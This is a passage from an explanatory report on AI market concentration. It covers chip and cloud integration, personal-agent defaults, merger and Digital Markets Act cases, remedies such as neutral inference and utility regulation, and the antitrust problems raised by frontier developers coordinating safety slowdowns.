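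But the same saving can hurt independent developers. If Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin and a rival has to pay it, Google can charge a price at which the rival loses money. The effect of integration on competition therefore depends a good deal on whether Google and Amazon rent their chips to other developers on reasonable terms. Integration also increases competition only in chip design. TSMC has made chips for Amazon, and any design that needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory relies on the same few suppliers. Nvidia could therefore lose much of its market share without reducing the supplier concentration shown in the table at the start of this section.

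### Default assistants and personal agents

A developer with a good model and plenty of chips still has to reach customers. In autumn 2026, this became an issue in the market for personal agents, which shop, make bookings and send messages on a user's behalf. According to Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one since mid-year. Colville links Google's assistant to 29 of the company's products, including Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps, and Microsoft's Copilot to 18, including Windows, Outlook and Word.

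These products put the owner's assistant in front of people who never looked for one, and they can give it data and functions that other assistants lack. To arrange a dental appointment, for example, an agent may need to read an email, check a calendar, find the surgery and pay a deposit. Google can connect its own assistant to all of these services, while a rival needs the user's permission for each one and depends on the connections Google offers. If Google let outside agents read a calendar but not change it, a rival's agent could not add the appointment, however good its model was.

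A default is a weaker barrier than a technical restriction, since a determined user can change it. But an agent that has learned someone's habits and is connected to a dozen of their accounts is harder to replace than a chatbot. Colville warns that a dominant agent could charge merchants high commissions and favour the sellers that pay. Users might not pay more for the agent itself, because they would bear the commissions through the prices of the goods they buy.

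The number of connected products a company has measures its opportunity to favour itself, not the harm it has done. ChatGPT won most chatbot sessions even though OpenAI had no phone system or office suite through which to distribute it. Apple controls the iPhone but, as Colville notes, is still struggling to make its assistant Siri work. Controlling distribution therefore cannot make up for a poor product, but it could determine which of two good products succeeds. OpenAI's lead in chatbots may also protect it less in agents, because a chatbot needs only what the user types, while an agent needs access to accounts that other companies control.

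Developers can also favour some customers over others. Korinek and Vipra give the example of OpenAI, which offered early access to GPT-4 to companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, while their competitors had to wait.

### Consolidation after a bust

If a financial crash weakens their rivals, large firms may not need to shut them out. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act beforehand. American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked at nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). According to Kshirsagar, financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

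AI investment is large enough to make the comparison reasonable. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, and cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify its planned spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of about $151 billion is less than a quarter of the revenue needed, although it has grown very fast and other firms also earn money from AI.

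Ramzanali expects that if investors lost confidence, the large companies would stop building data centres, especially ones they do not own. Some of the smaller firms that rent computing capacity to them would then fail. Independent developers would also be exposed, because they rely more on outside investors than the technology giants do. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School considers the giants well insulated. They are not fully protected, because they have borrowed heavily and own shares in the developers that would be in trouble.

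A developer that could not pay for its compute would probably turn first to its cloud provider, which may already be its largest creditor and one of its shareholders. The provider could cancel the debt in return for the developer's staff and a licence to its models, much as Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired staff from struggling start-ups in 2024. Anthropic is unlikely to be the first to need such a deal. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, out of $141 billion raised. But the cash, investments and credit it later reported cover only about 16 percent of its spending commitments.

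Crashes can also make entry cheaper. The telecoms bust of the early 2000s left behind fibre-optic cable that internet companies used for decades. Nandlall (2026) suggests in *What will an AI crash look like?* that an AI crash could similarly let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply for the next phase of growth. Kshirsagar doubts that newcomers would benefit, because AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years. Two-year-old chips would be of little use against rivals with the latest ones.

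Both could be right, because they are considering different assets. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and they are hard to replace when a new American power plant waits about five years to join the grid. But an entrant taking over a cheap site would still have to buy new servers, which are the largest part of the cost. The old chips could run open-weight models for companies and universities but would be little help in training a frontier model. Kshirsagar suggests that open weights could be the useful asset left after a bust, since they do not wear out. Somebody would still have to pay for the next generation of models, and Ramzanali expects research to be among the first things companies cut.

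## What competition law and public alternatives can do

Governments can limit the power of a dominant developer or supplier by stopping it from buying other firms, making it treat rivals fairly, splitting it up, regulating its prices or funding a public competitor. Most of the cases so far concern cloud companies, a chip designer and a messaging app, and very few concern the developers of AI models.

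### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities can review a merger before it does any harm, then clear it, attach conditions or try to block it. But many important AI deals leave both companies formally independent, and authorities differ on how much influence one company must gain over the other before they can review the deal. American law covers any purchase of shares that may substantially reduce competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority must find "material influence", and the European Commission must usually find lasting control.

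In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained a share of revenue and some consultation and exclusivity rights, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change provider and could give the investor confidential information about a competitor.

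The British authority examined the same three partnerships and found that none qualified for a merger investigation. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, reasoning that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, but cleared the deal. Several EU countries also asked the European Commission to review the deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals in September 2024.

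The largest open case is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The European Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). Nvidia is paying about 86 times that revenue, so turnover is a poor guide to what the site is worth to Nvidia. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026 on whether the Commission could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of the software firm Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold. A win for Nvidia would make it harder for the Commission to review important deals below the threshold.

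The concentration index does not help here either, because Hugging Face sells no chips and buying it would not change Nvidia's share of the chip market. The US Department of Justice is instead asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offers larger chip allocations to customers who also buy its networking equipment, according to Reuters' sources as relayed by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That inquiry began under the previous administration and may never lead to a lawsuit.

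Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. Authorities often accept such promises as conditions, but this one would be difficult to police because Nvidia could keep support for every rival's chips and still make its own the easiest to use.

A crash would make harmful mergers harder to block. American and European authorities may allow such a merger if the target would otherwise fail and no less harmful buyer exists. A series of approved rescues could therefore produce the consolidation that Wheeler fears.

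### Portability, equal access and defaults

Other rules apply to firms that are already powerful. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026), the companies have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover if they do not.

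The Act usually applies to companies that meet numerical thresholds, including at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies had avoided these thresholds because they sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore relied on a market investigation, which can consider lock-in, switching costs and ownership of related services. It opened the case in November 2025 and gave the companies its preliminary findings in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The process will have taken almost 19 months from the opening of the case to the compliance deadline.

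The two duties that matter most for AI require Amazon and Microsoft to let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds and move their data continuously and in real time. An AI start-up could then keep its data with Amazon while using another firm's model, or leave Amazon altogether. But Kirkwood points out that few of the Act's other articles suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law is adequate for it. Portable data is also of limited use to a developer whose software runs only on Amazon's chips, or when no other cloud has chips to spare. The designation does not cover Google's cloud, which has about 14 percent of the world market, although Google trains its own frontier models.

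A duty of equal access goes further, because it makes a firm open its own sales channel to competitors. Meta had barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then offered to readmit them for a fee. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access until an antitrust investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

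An authority that orders access also has to set its price, and the Commission restored the earlier terms, which include free service messages. Meta objects that European businesses which pay for WhatsApp will now subsidise OpenAI. This objection has some merit, though Meta had offered those terms before it had a competing assistant to protect. The order's main strength is its speed. If the length of task that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will grow about 93-fold during a three-year investigation (2^(36/5.5)), and the excluded firms may have left the market by the end.

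A milder remedy is to regulate how default assistants are chosen. A regulator can require the owner of a phone operating system to ask users which assistant they want, or a court can ban contracts that reserve the default position for one firm. An American judge imposed such a ban in September 2025, barring Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini assistant. These remedies mainly help assistants that people already know and want, and they do not give the chosen assistant access to the user's calendar or email.

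### The neutral inference proposal

None of these rules directly addresses a developer that sells a model to companies while competing against them. For example, a firm that makes a coding tool may rent its model from a developer that has its own coding tool. The developer can put that firm at a disadvantage without refusing service or raising its price. It can answer the firm's requests a little more slowly, reject more of them at busy times, or hold back a new feature for a few months. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a remedy they call neutral inference.

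Besanson and Celani's proposal applies only to a provider that meets three conditions. Other companies' products must rely on its model so heavily that switching would require substantial re-engineering or measurably worsen cost, quality or legal compliance. The provider must sell products that compete with those customers' products. It must also be able to disadvantage those customers by means other than price. Market share is not a condition because the market is hard to define when the same model is an ingredient in some products and a substitute for others.

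The first duty on such a provider is equal service quality. Its own products may not get materially better service than similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. An auditor would send the same kinds of request through both routes, holding constant the region, the load and the level of service the customer has paid for. The comparison uses the slowest requests as well as typical ones, since delays at busy times do the most damage. If 95 percent of requests from the provider's own assistant finish within 2.0 seconds and 95 percent of a rival's within 2.4, the gap is

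(2.4 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 20 percent

Besanson and Celani suggest flagging gaps above about 15 percent that last for a rolling seven-day period, unless the provider can document an objective reason. A provider's own product may be faster because it runs in the same building as the model, so the auditor has to separate that advantage from deliberate delay. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or users' private data to run the test.

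The second duty concerns routing, which is an AI agent's choice among outside services. When a user asks an agent to book a hotel, the provider would have to record which booking services were eligible, how the agent ranked them, which one it chose and whether any commercial deal affected the result. An auditor could then check whether the provider's partners are chosen more often than their quality and coverage explain. The record would not include the model's private reasoning.

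The third duty is to offer similar customers the same terms, with a quick way to settle disputes. Such terms are called "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", a phrase from patent licensing, where owners of essential patents promise to offer them. Enforcement of all three duties would rely on periodic audits, temporary orders when an auditor finds discrimination, and fines based on the provider's revenue from inference.

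The proposal is unusually easy to test, but equal terms do not guarantee fair competition. Suppose the provider charges everyone $8 for inference that costs it $2 to supply. A coding tool that uses this much inference has $2 of other costs and sells for $9, so an independent seller loses $1. The provider can charge its own coding division the same $8, but that money stays within the firm, which still makes $5 overall. An authority would need a further rule against squeezing rivals' margins, which would bring it close to regulating prices.

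A provider could also keep a permanent gap of 14 percent. Besanson and Celani cite economic research suggesting that a gatekeeper may prefer its rivals "living but not thriving", because such rivals make its platform more attractive without threatening its own products. Safety also gives providers a legitimate reason to restrict some customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. An auditor would have to decide whether a particular restriction is meant to prevent harm or to protect the provider's commercial advantage, and might lack the expertise.

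Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for the gatekeeper test because it has the largest share of corporate API spending and sells tools that compete with its customers'. It is much less certain whether those customers could leave at reasonable cost. If they can, they already have a remedy and the duties should not apply. The proposal would probably need a new law in the United States. Besanson and Celani note that courts there are reluctant to impose broad duties to deal with rivals, a position the Supreme Court reinforced in *Trinko* (2004).

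### Separating cloud companies from AI developers

Separation removes the motive for favouritism by stopping a company from owning both a cloud business and an AI developer. A court can order it after finding that a firm has abused a monopoly, or a legislature can require it of every firm in an industry. Amazon, for example, might have to sell either its cloud or the division that trains Ergo. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI through price, bundling and preferential access to compute. A separated cloud company would have little reason to do this.

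Structural separation would also lose the benefits of integration, such as avoiding a second markup and giving a company enough work of its own to justify designing chips. A rule that forced Google to sell its chip business could weaken Nvidia's strongest challenger. A rule that covered only full ownership would let cloud companies keep their influence through minority stakes and long contracts, but banning those too would deprive independent developers of some of their largest backers. Courts are also wary of ordering separation. The judge who restricted Google's distribution deals refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

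### Regulating AI like a utility

If one developer really could serve the market most cheaply, splitting it up would waste money. The traditional answer for railways and power grids is to accept the monopoly and regulate it. Lawyers call this body of rules networks, platforms and utilities law. A commission typically sets the revenue a firm may collect:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + *r* × assets

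Here *r* is a permitted rate of return. A developer with $10 billion in running costs, $5 billion in depreciation, $20 billion in assets and a permitted return of 10 percent could collect $17 billion. If it expected to sell 10 quadrillion tokens, the regulated price would be $1.70 per million.

That price would soon be out of date. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, so a year later a competitive price for the same quality might be 17 to 34 cents. The formula also rewards a firm for owning more assets, which is an odd incentive in an industry that already spends heavily on data centres.

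Goldstein and Salib think regulation of this kind would be a disaster for AI, mainly because the government would have to decide what counts as progress. A regulator has to specify the quality of service, and even leading researchers disagree about how to improve models. In their view, the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also cite a textbook observation that regulation often outlives the monopoly it was meant for. American railways faced serious competition from trucks from the 1920s, and fixed-line telephones later faced it from wireless ones.

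The case for price regulation would be stronger if AI progress slowed and only one developer remained. Costs would then be more predictable, and regulation would discourage less innovation.

### A publicly owned developer

A government can compete with AI companies by funding, training and releasing its own models. It would not have to accuse anyone of an offence or earn a profit. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of this approach because private investment is already enormous, and a public laboratory would have to bid for the same chips and for engineers whose pay packages at Meta reportedly reached $100 million. Much of its spending might displace private spending. They would, however, support a public project with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue.

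Their objection applies mainly to a public laboratory that tries to lead. A public developer that stayed a few months behind the frontier could cost far less and still give customers an alternative when a private seller raised its price. Open-weight models already provide that alternative, and Chinese firms and their investors pay for most of it. A public developer would therefore add little to competition today, but it would be valuable insurance in case those firms stopped publishing weights. It could also serve languages with no commercial market, as the Swiss and New Zealand projects do. Political control is also a risk, because a government could cut the budget after an election or favour its own model in public contracts.

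### Intervening early or waiting

Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to use several of these tools now. According to Goldstein and Salib, the professors argue that waiting would ignore existing harm and leave governments facing a consolidated monopolist with strong reasons to resist. Ribera similarly says in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) that competition in a fast-moving market can disappear long before an authority reaches a final decision.

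Goldstein and Salib argue against intervening for now, even if AI had some features of a natural monopoly. They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for a theory of growth in which firms innovate to win temporary profits. Innovation is greatest when competition is neither absent nor so strong that it eliminates profit, because firms have little reason to improve without competitors and no reason to invest without the prospect of profit.

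A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn after innovating minus the profit it earns now. Suppose a clear leader earns $10 billion a year, a firm tied with its rival earns $4 billion, and a firm that has fallen behind earns nothing. If competition between tied firms becomes fiercer, their profits might fall to $1 billion each.

| Competition between level firms | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
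|---|---|---|
| Mild | $10bn − $4bn = $6bn | $4bn − $0 = $4bn |
| Fierce | $10bn − $1bn = $9bn | $1bn − $0 = $1bn |

Fierce competition pushes firms that are level with their rivals to innovate more to escape it, but it discourages firms that are behind. A 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues describes both effects. Aghion and Howitt's original 1992 model included only the discouraging effect.

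The theory supports Goldstein and Salib's objection to price caps, which would directly cut the leader's $10 billion. It gives weaker support for doing nothing, because the leading developers are close together, and the theory predicts that more competition would increase innovation in that case. Goldstein and Salib accept that remedies designed to increase competition are compatible with their analysis. They also limit their case to AI models and agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

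In one future scenario, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6 percent of the world economy, with profit margins of around 1 percent. Prices barely exceed the marginal cost of energy and compute. It is hard to see how the companies would pay for training, or where the temporary profits in the rest of the argument would come from.

A government has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the market will close without intervention, *D* the damage if the government waits and it does close, and *M* the damage from intervening unnecessarily. Early action is worthwhile when

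*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

If *p* is 20 percent, *D* must be more than four times *M*. Portability rules are cheap and easy to repeal, so they can pass this test even if a closed market is unlikely. Breaking up a company is expensive and hard to reverse, so it requires much stronger evidence. The test somewhat favors intervention because it assumes that the remedy works.

Narechania and Sitaraman's case would be stronger if a single developer stayed ahead through several generations of models while its margins rose. It would also be stronger if open-weight models fell further behind, fewer new companies entered the market, or audits found persistent gaps in service quality. Evidence for waiting would include the lead changing often, customers switching when prices rise, and early profits disappearing once followers arrive.

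As of late 2026, Anthropic's share of corporate API spending has grown and open models have stopped catching up, but Anthropic's margins are modest, prices are falling, and rivals' models remain close. This evidence justifies portability rules, careful merger review and perhaps trial audits of service quality, but not yet price regulation or separation.

### Remedies in four possible markets

A remedy designed for today's market may be useless in a different one. Gahntz describes four possible futures: Generic AI (interchangeable models that are cheap to build), Brent Crude AI (interchangeable and expensive), Specialized Frontiers (distinct and cheap) and Big AI (distinct and expensive). The table shows how each remedy would work in each future.

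| Remedy | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Useful for chips and cloud | Vital, since few producers remain | Useful, but many deals are small enough to escape it | Vital |
| Cloud portability | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful, if other clouds have capacity |
| Neutral inference | Unnecessary, since customers can leave | Rarely needed | Useful in fields with one strong model | Most useful |
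| Separating cloud from models | Little benefit | Could remove the firms able to pay for training | Some benefit | Strongest case, high cost |
| Price regulation | Harmful | Only if competition fails | Impractical for so many products | Last resort |
| Public developer | Affordable, little needed | Expensive, but could restrain prices | Useful for neglected fields | Very expensive and probably behind |

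Merger review and cloud portability help in all four futures. Gahntz also expects cloud portability to help in most or all of them, along with interoperability, careful use of public purchasing, and structural conditions on public spending on AI. All four futures carry a risk of concentration somewhere in the supply chain, so cheap models would move the concentration to another part of the chain.

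Tech Policy Press makes a broader version of this point in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, arguing that interchangeable models would change which companies shape AI policy and what they want from it. In the Brent Crude future, for example, the main concern would be collusion. Suppose *N* identical firms share a monopoly profit equally, and any firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar of profit in the next period is worth *δ* dollars today, cooperating is worth (1/*N*)/(1 − *δ*) of one period's monopoly profit and cheating is worth 1. Collusion therefore holds when

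*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

With three firms, the discount factor *δ* must be at least 0.67 to sustain collusion, and with ten it must be at least 0.90, so collusion is easier with fewer firms. Developers publish their API prices, so rivals would notice a cut almost at once. Antitrust law can punish an agreement to keep prices high, but it is much harder to use against firms that follow one another's prices without an agreement.

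### Bottlenecks in other countries

American and European authorities can act against a foreign company whose conduct harms competition in their own markets, because it usually has sales or property there. This gives them some power over TSMC and ASML. But having no competitors is not illegal in itself, and a court cannot create a competitor to ASML. Competition law can do even less when a government restricts supply, as China does with gallium. Courts rarely judge the acts of foreign states, and a company can often defend itself by showing that its government required its conduct.

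Europe has more leverage over cloud companies than most regions. European firms supplied only 15 percent of the region's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Kirkwood, yet the Commission could still impose duties on Amazon and Microsoft because neither wants to give up European customers. Kenya and Bangladesh have no comparable leverage, since a cloud company threatened with a large fine could leave without losing much business. The new portability duties also protect only users in the EU. A start-up in Nairobi will benefit from them if Amazon decides it is simpler to offer the same terms everywhere.

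## When safety requires rivals to cooperate

Antitrust law is meant to make developers compete harder, but a developer under pressure to release its model first has less time to test it. Developers could relieve that pressure by agreeing to slow down together, though a court might treat them as a cartel.

### Why developers may cut safety work

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns of a race to the bottom in which developers sacrifice safety to keep up with one another. Felstead, a lawyer, draws on a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call the race a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the others.

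Suppose two developers share a market that yields $10 billion a year in profit. Each can finish its safety tests or rush its model out. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one rushes, it takes $7 billion. Each developer that rushes also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each of them $30 billion, which lowers each one's expected profit by $1.5 billion.

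| Expected profit (illustration) | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A $5.0bn, B $5.0bn | A $1.5bn, B $5.5bn |
| A rushes | A $5.5bn, B $1.5bn | A $2.0bn, B $2.0bn |

Whatever B does, A earns $0.5 billion more by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn $2 billion each, when they could have had $5 billion. In general, if *g* is the profit that a rushing developer takes from a careful one, and *c* is the accident cost it brings on itself, rushing pays whenever

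*g* > *c*

even though each firm ends up 2*c* worse off when both do it.

An agreement between rivals is only one way to stop a race. The table leaves out harm to the public, and a law that made developers pay for that harm would raise *c*. In this example, any penalty above $0.5 billion for rushing would make full testing the better choice for both firms. Customers can also help by avoiding models they don't trust, which lowers *g*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls competition on safety a "race to the top" and says it has been Anthropic's strategy from the beginning.

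Most of the evidence for the race comes from people who are in it. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). These employees are well placed to know about the pressure, but their statement doesn't show how much testing their companies have skipped.

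### How a slowdown can work like a cartel

Members of a cartel raise their profits by producing less. Frontier developers could do the same by improving their models more slowly. Suppose two developers each spend $8 billion on a new model every six months because each would lose customers if it fell behind. If they agree to release one model a year, each saves $8 billion a year, and customers keep paying because the rival's model is just as old. The agreement has this effect whether the firms wanted more time for testing or just more profit. It is less profitable if trailing developers outside the agreement keep improving their models and customers can switch to those.

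Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without that inquiry, because they are so often harmful. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, so developers that agreed to delay their models might not be allowed to argue in court that the delay was reasonable.

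### Cooperation on threats, tests and timing

Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation of this kind if the companies leave out commercially sensitive facts such as planned prices and release dates.

Developers are still cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the testimony, antitrust concerns had made members careful even in discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it. This probably makes copying easier. Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration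 on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account could easily pass for an ordinary customer, especially if the same people spread their requests over several companies.

Agreeing on test standards is somewhat riskier. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. If the companies have a contract, courts must apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But researchers who want to share findings quickly often have no contract. A shared standard could also exclude competitors, for instance if large developers chose tests that only a company with a huge computing cluster could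 run.

Agreeing when to train or release models is by far the riskiest. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The antitrust risk depends on what commits them to pausing:

| Form of pause | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
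|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Contract | They promise one another to pause after a failed test | High, since courts usually condemn limits on output outright |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Substantial, though objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
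| Legal requirement | They obey a law | None |

A voluntary pause is legally safe but doesn't change the payoffs. In the earlier example, if only one developer is careful, it earns $1.5 billion while its rival earns $5.5 billion. A legal requirement can change the payoffs for both firms without an agreement between them, but a government must be willing to impose it.

### Amodei's September essay and *Buist v. Anthropic*

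On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei also wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin.

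Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

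Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Those statements show that the executives shared an aim, but the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because rivals behave alike. Altman's remark about not waiting could mean that OpenAI had begun to coordinate with its rivals or that it planned to act alone. Internal messages about release dates would be much better evidence.

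Harm will also be hard to prove, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models at lower prices in November. An effective cartel would be unlikely to do that, although the plaintiffs could reply that progress would have been even faster without one.

### The November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes part of the plan as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better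 successors.

This plan largely avoids the legal problem in the September essay, because a company that waits when the law requires it to is not conspiring. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. In September, Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why the companies wanted rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

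Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would benefit from any rule that froze the current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. But a waiting period could hurt Anthropic more than the developers behind it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one by Raschka's measure. A 90-day wait that applied only to the leading American developers could use up nearly all of that lead. The plan's effect on competition will therefore depend on which developers have to wait and who designs the tests.

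### The proposed antitrust exemption

A bill on safety cooperation was already before Congress when Amodei wrote the first essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced it in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other deal with certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

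The covered risks include theft or distillation by China and other hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Price-fixing and dividing the market would remain illegal.

These rules limit the companies' motives strictly but protect customers less. The Justice Department would not have to approve a delay, the bill sets no time limit, and the written notice would stay secret. If the companies' motives were good, the government could stop a delay only by showing that it would probably make the security risks worse, not by showing that it harmed customers too much. Felstead's proposal to allow pauses only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process would be a better design.

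The bill could also strengthen the leading developers by helping them resist distillation. Just Security, whose contributors advised the bill's sponsors, discusses releasing powerful models only to trusted partners at first. Companies would have to do this together, since a follower needs access to only one of several comparable models to distill it. The delay would keep dangerous cyber capabilities out of circulation for longer, but it would also hold back the cheaper models that now give customers an alternative. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

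Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But opposition is strong. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead to give safety talks a proper structure until there is real leadership in Washington. A broad exemption does seem hard to justify when the least risky cooperation is probably already legal.

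Doubt about the law can still deter companies from cooperating. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They could issue a statement on AI safety, as they did on cybersecurity in 2014, but it would not stop private lawsuits such as *Buist*. Partly for this reason, Congress passed an antitrust exemption in 2015 for sharing cybersecurity information. A similar exemption for sharing information about AI threats and for joint testing would remove most of the doubt without letting rivals decide together when to release their products.

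### Which safety rules keep small developers out

Legislation avoids the cartel problem, but it can still reduce competition if only large developers can afford to comply. This is most likely with rules that cost every developer about the same. Suppose audits, resident evaluators and paperwork cost $30 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of Anthropic's annual run rate of $81 billion, but 30 percent of the budget of a start-up with $100 million to spend. Licensing can be even more burdensome, because an applicant has to pay its engineers and rent chips while it waits for permission. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

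Flat penalties have a similar bias. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal for licensed private auditors to inspect frontier developers, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the two-developer example, only a penalty of more than $500 million changed either firm's choice. A penalty based on revenue would deter large companies without ruining small ones. NetChoice, an industry group, also objects that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, a serious risk for a start-up whose main asset is an unpublished method.

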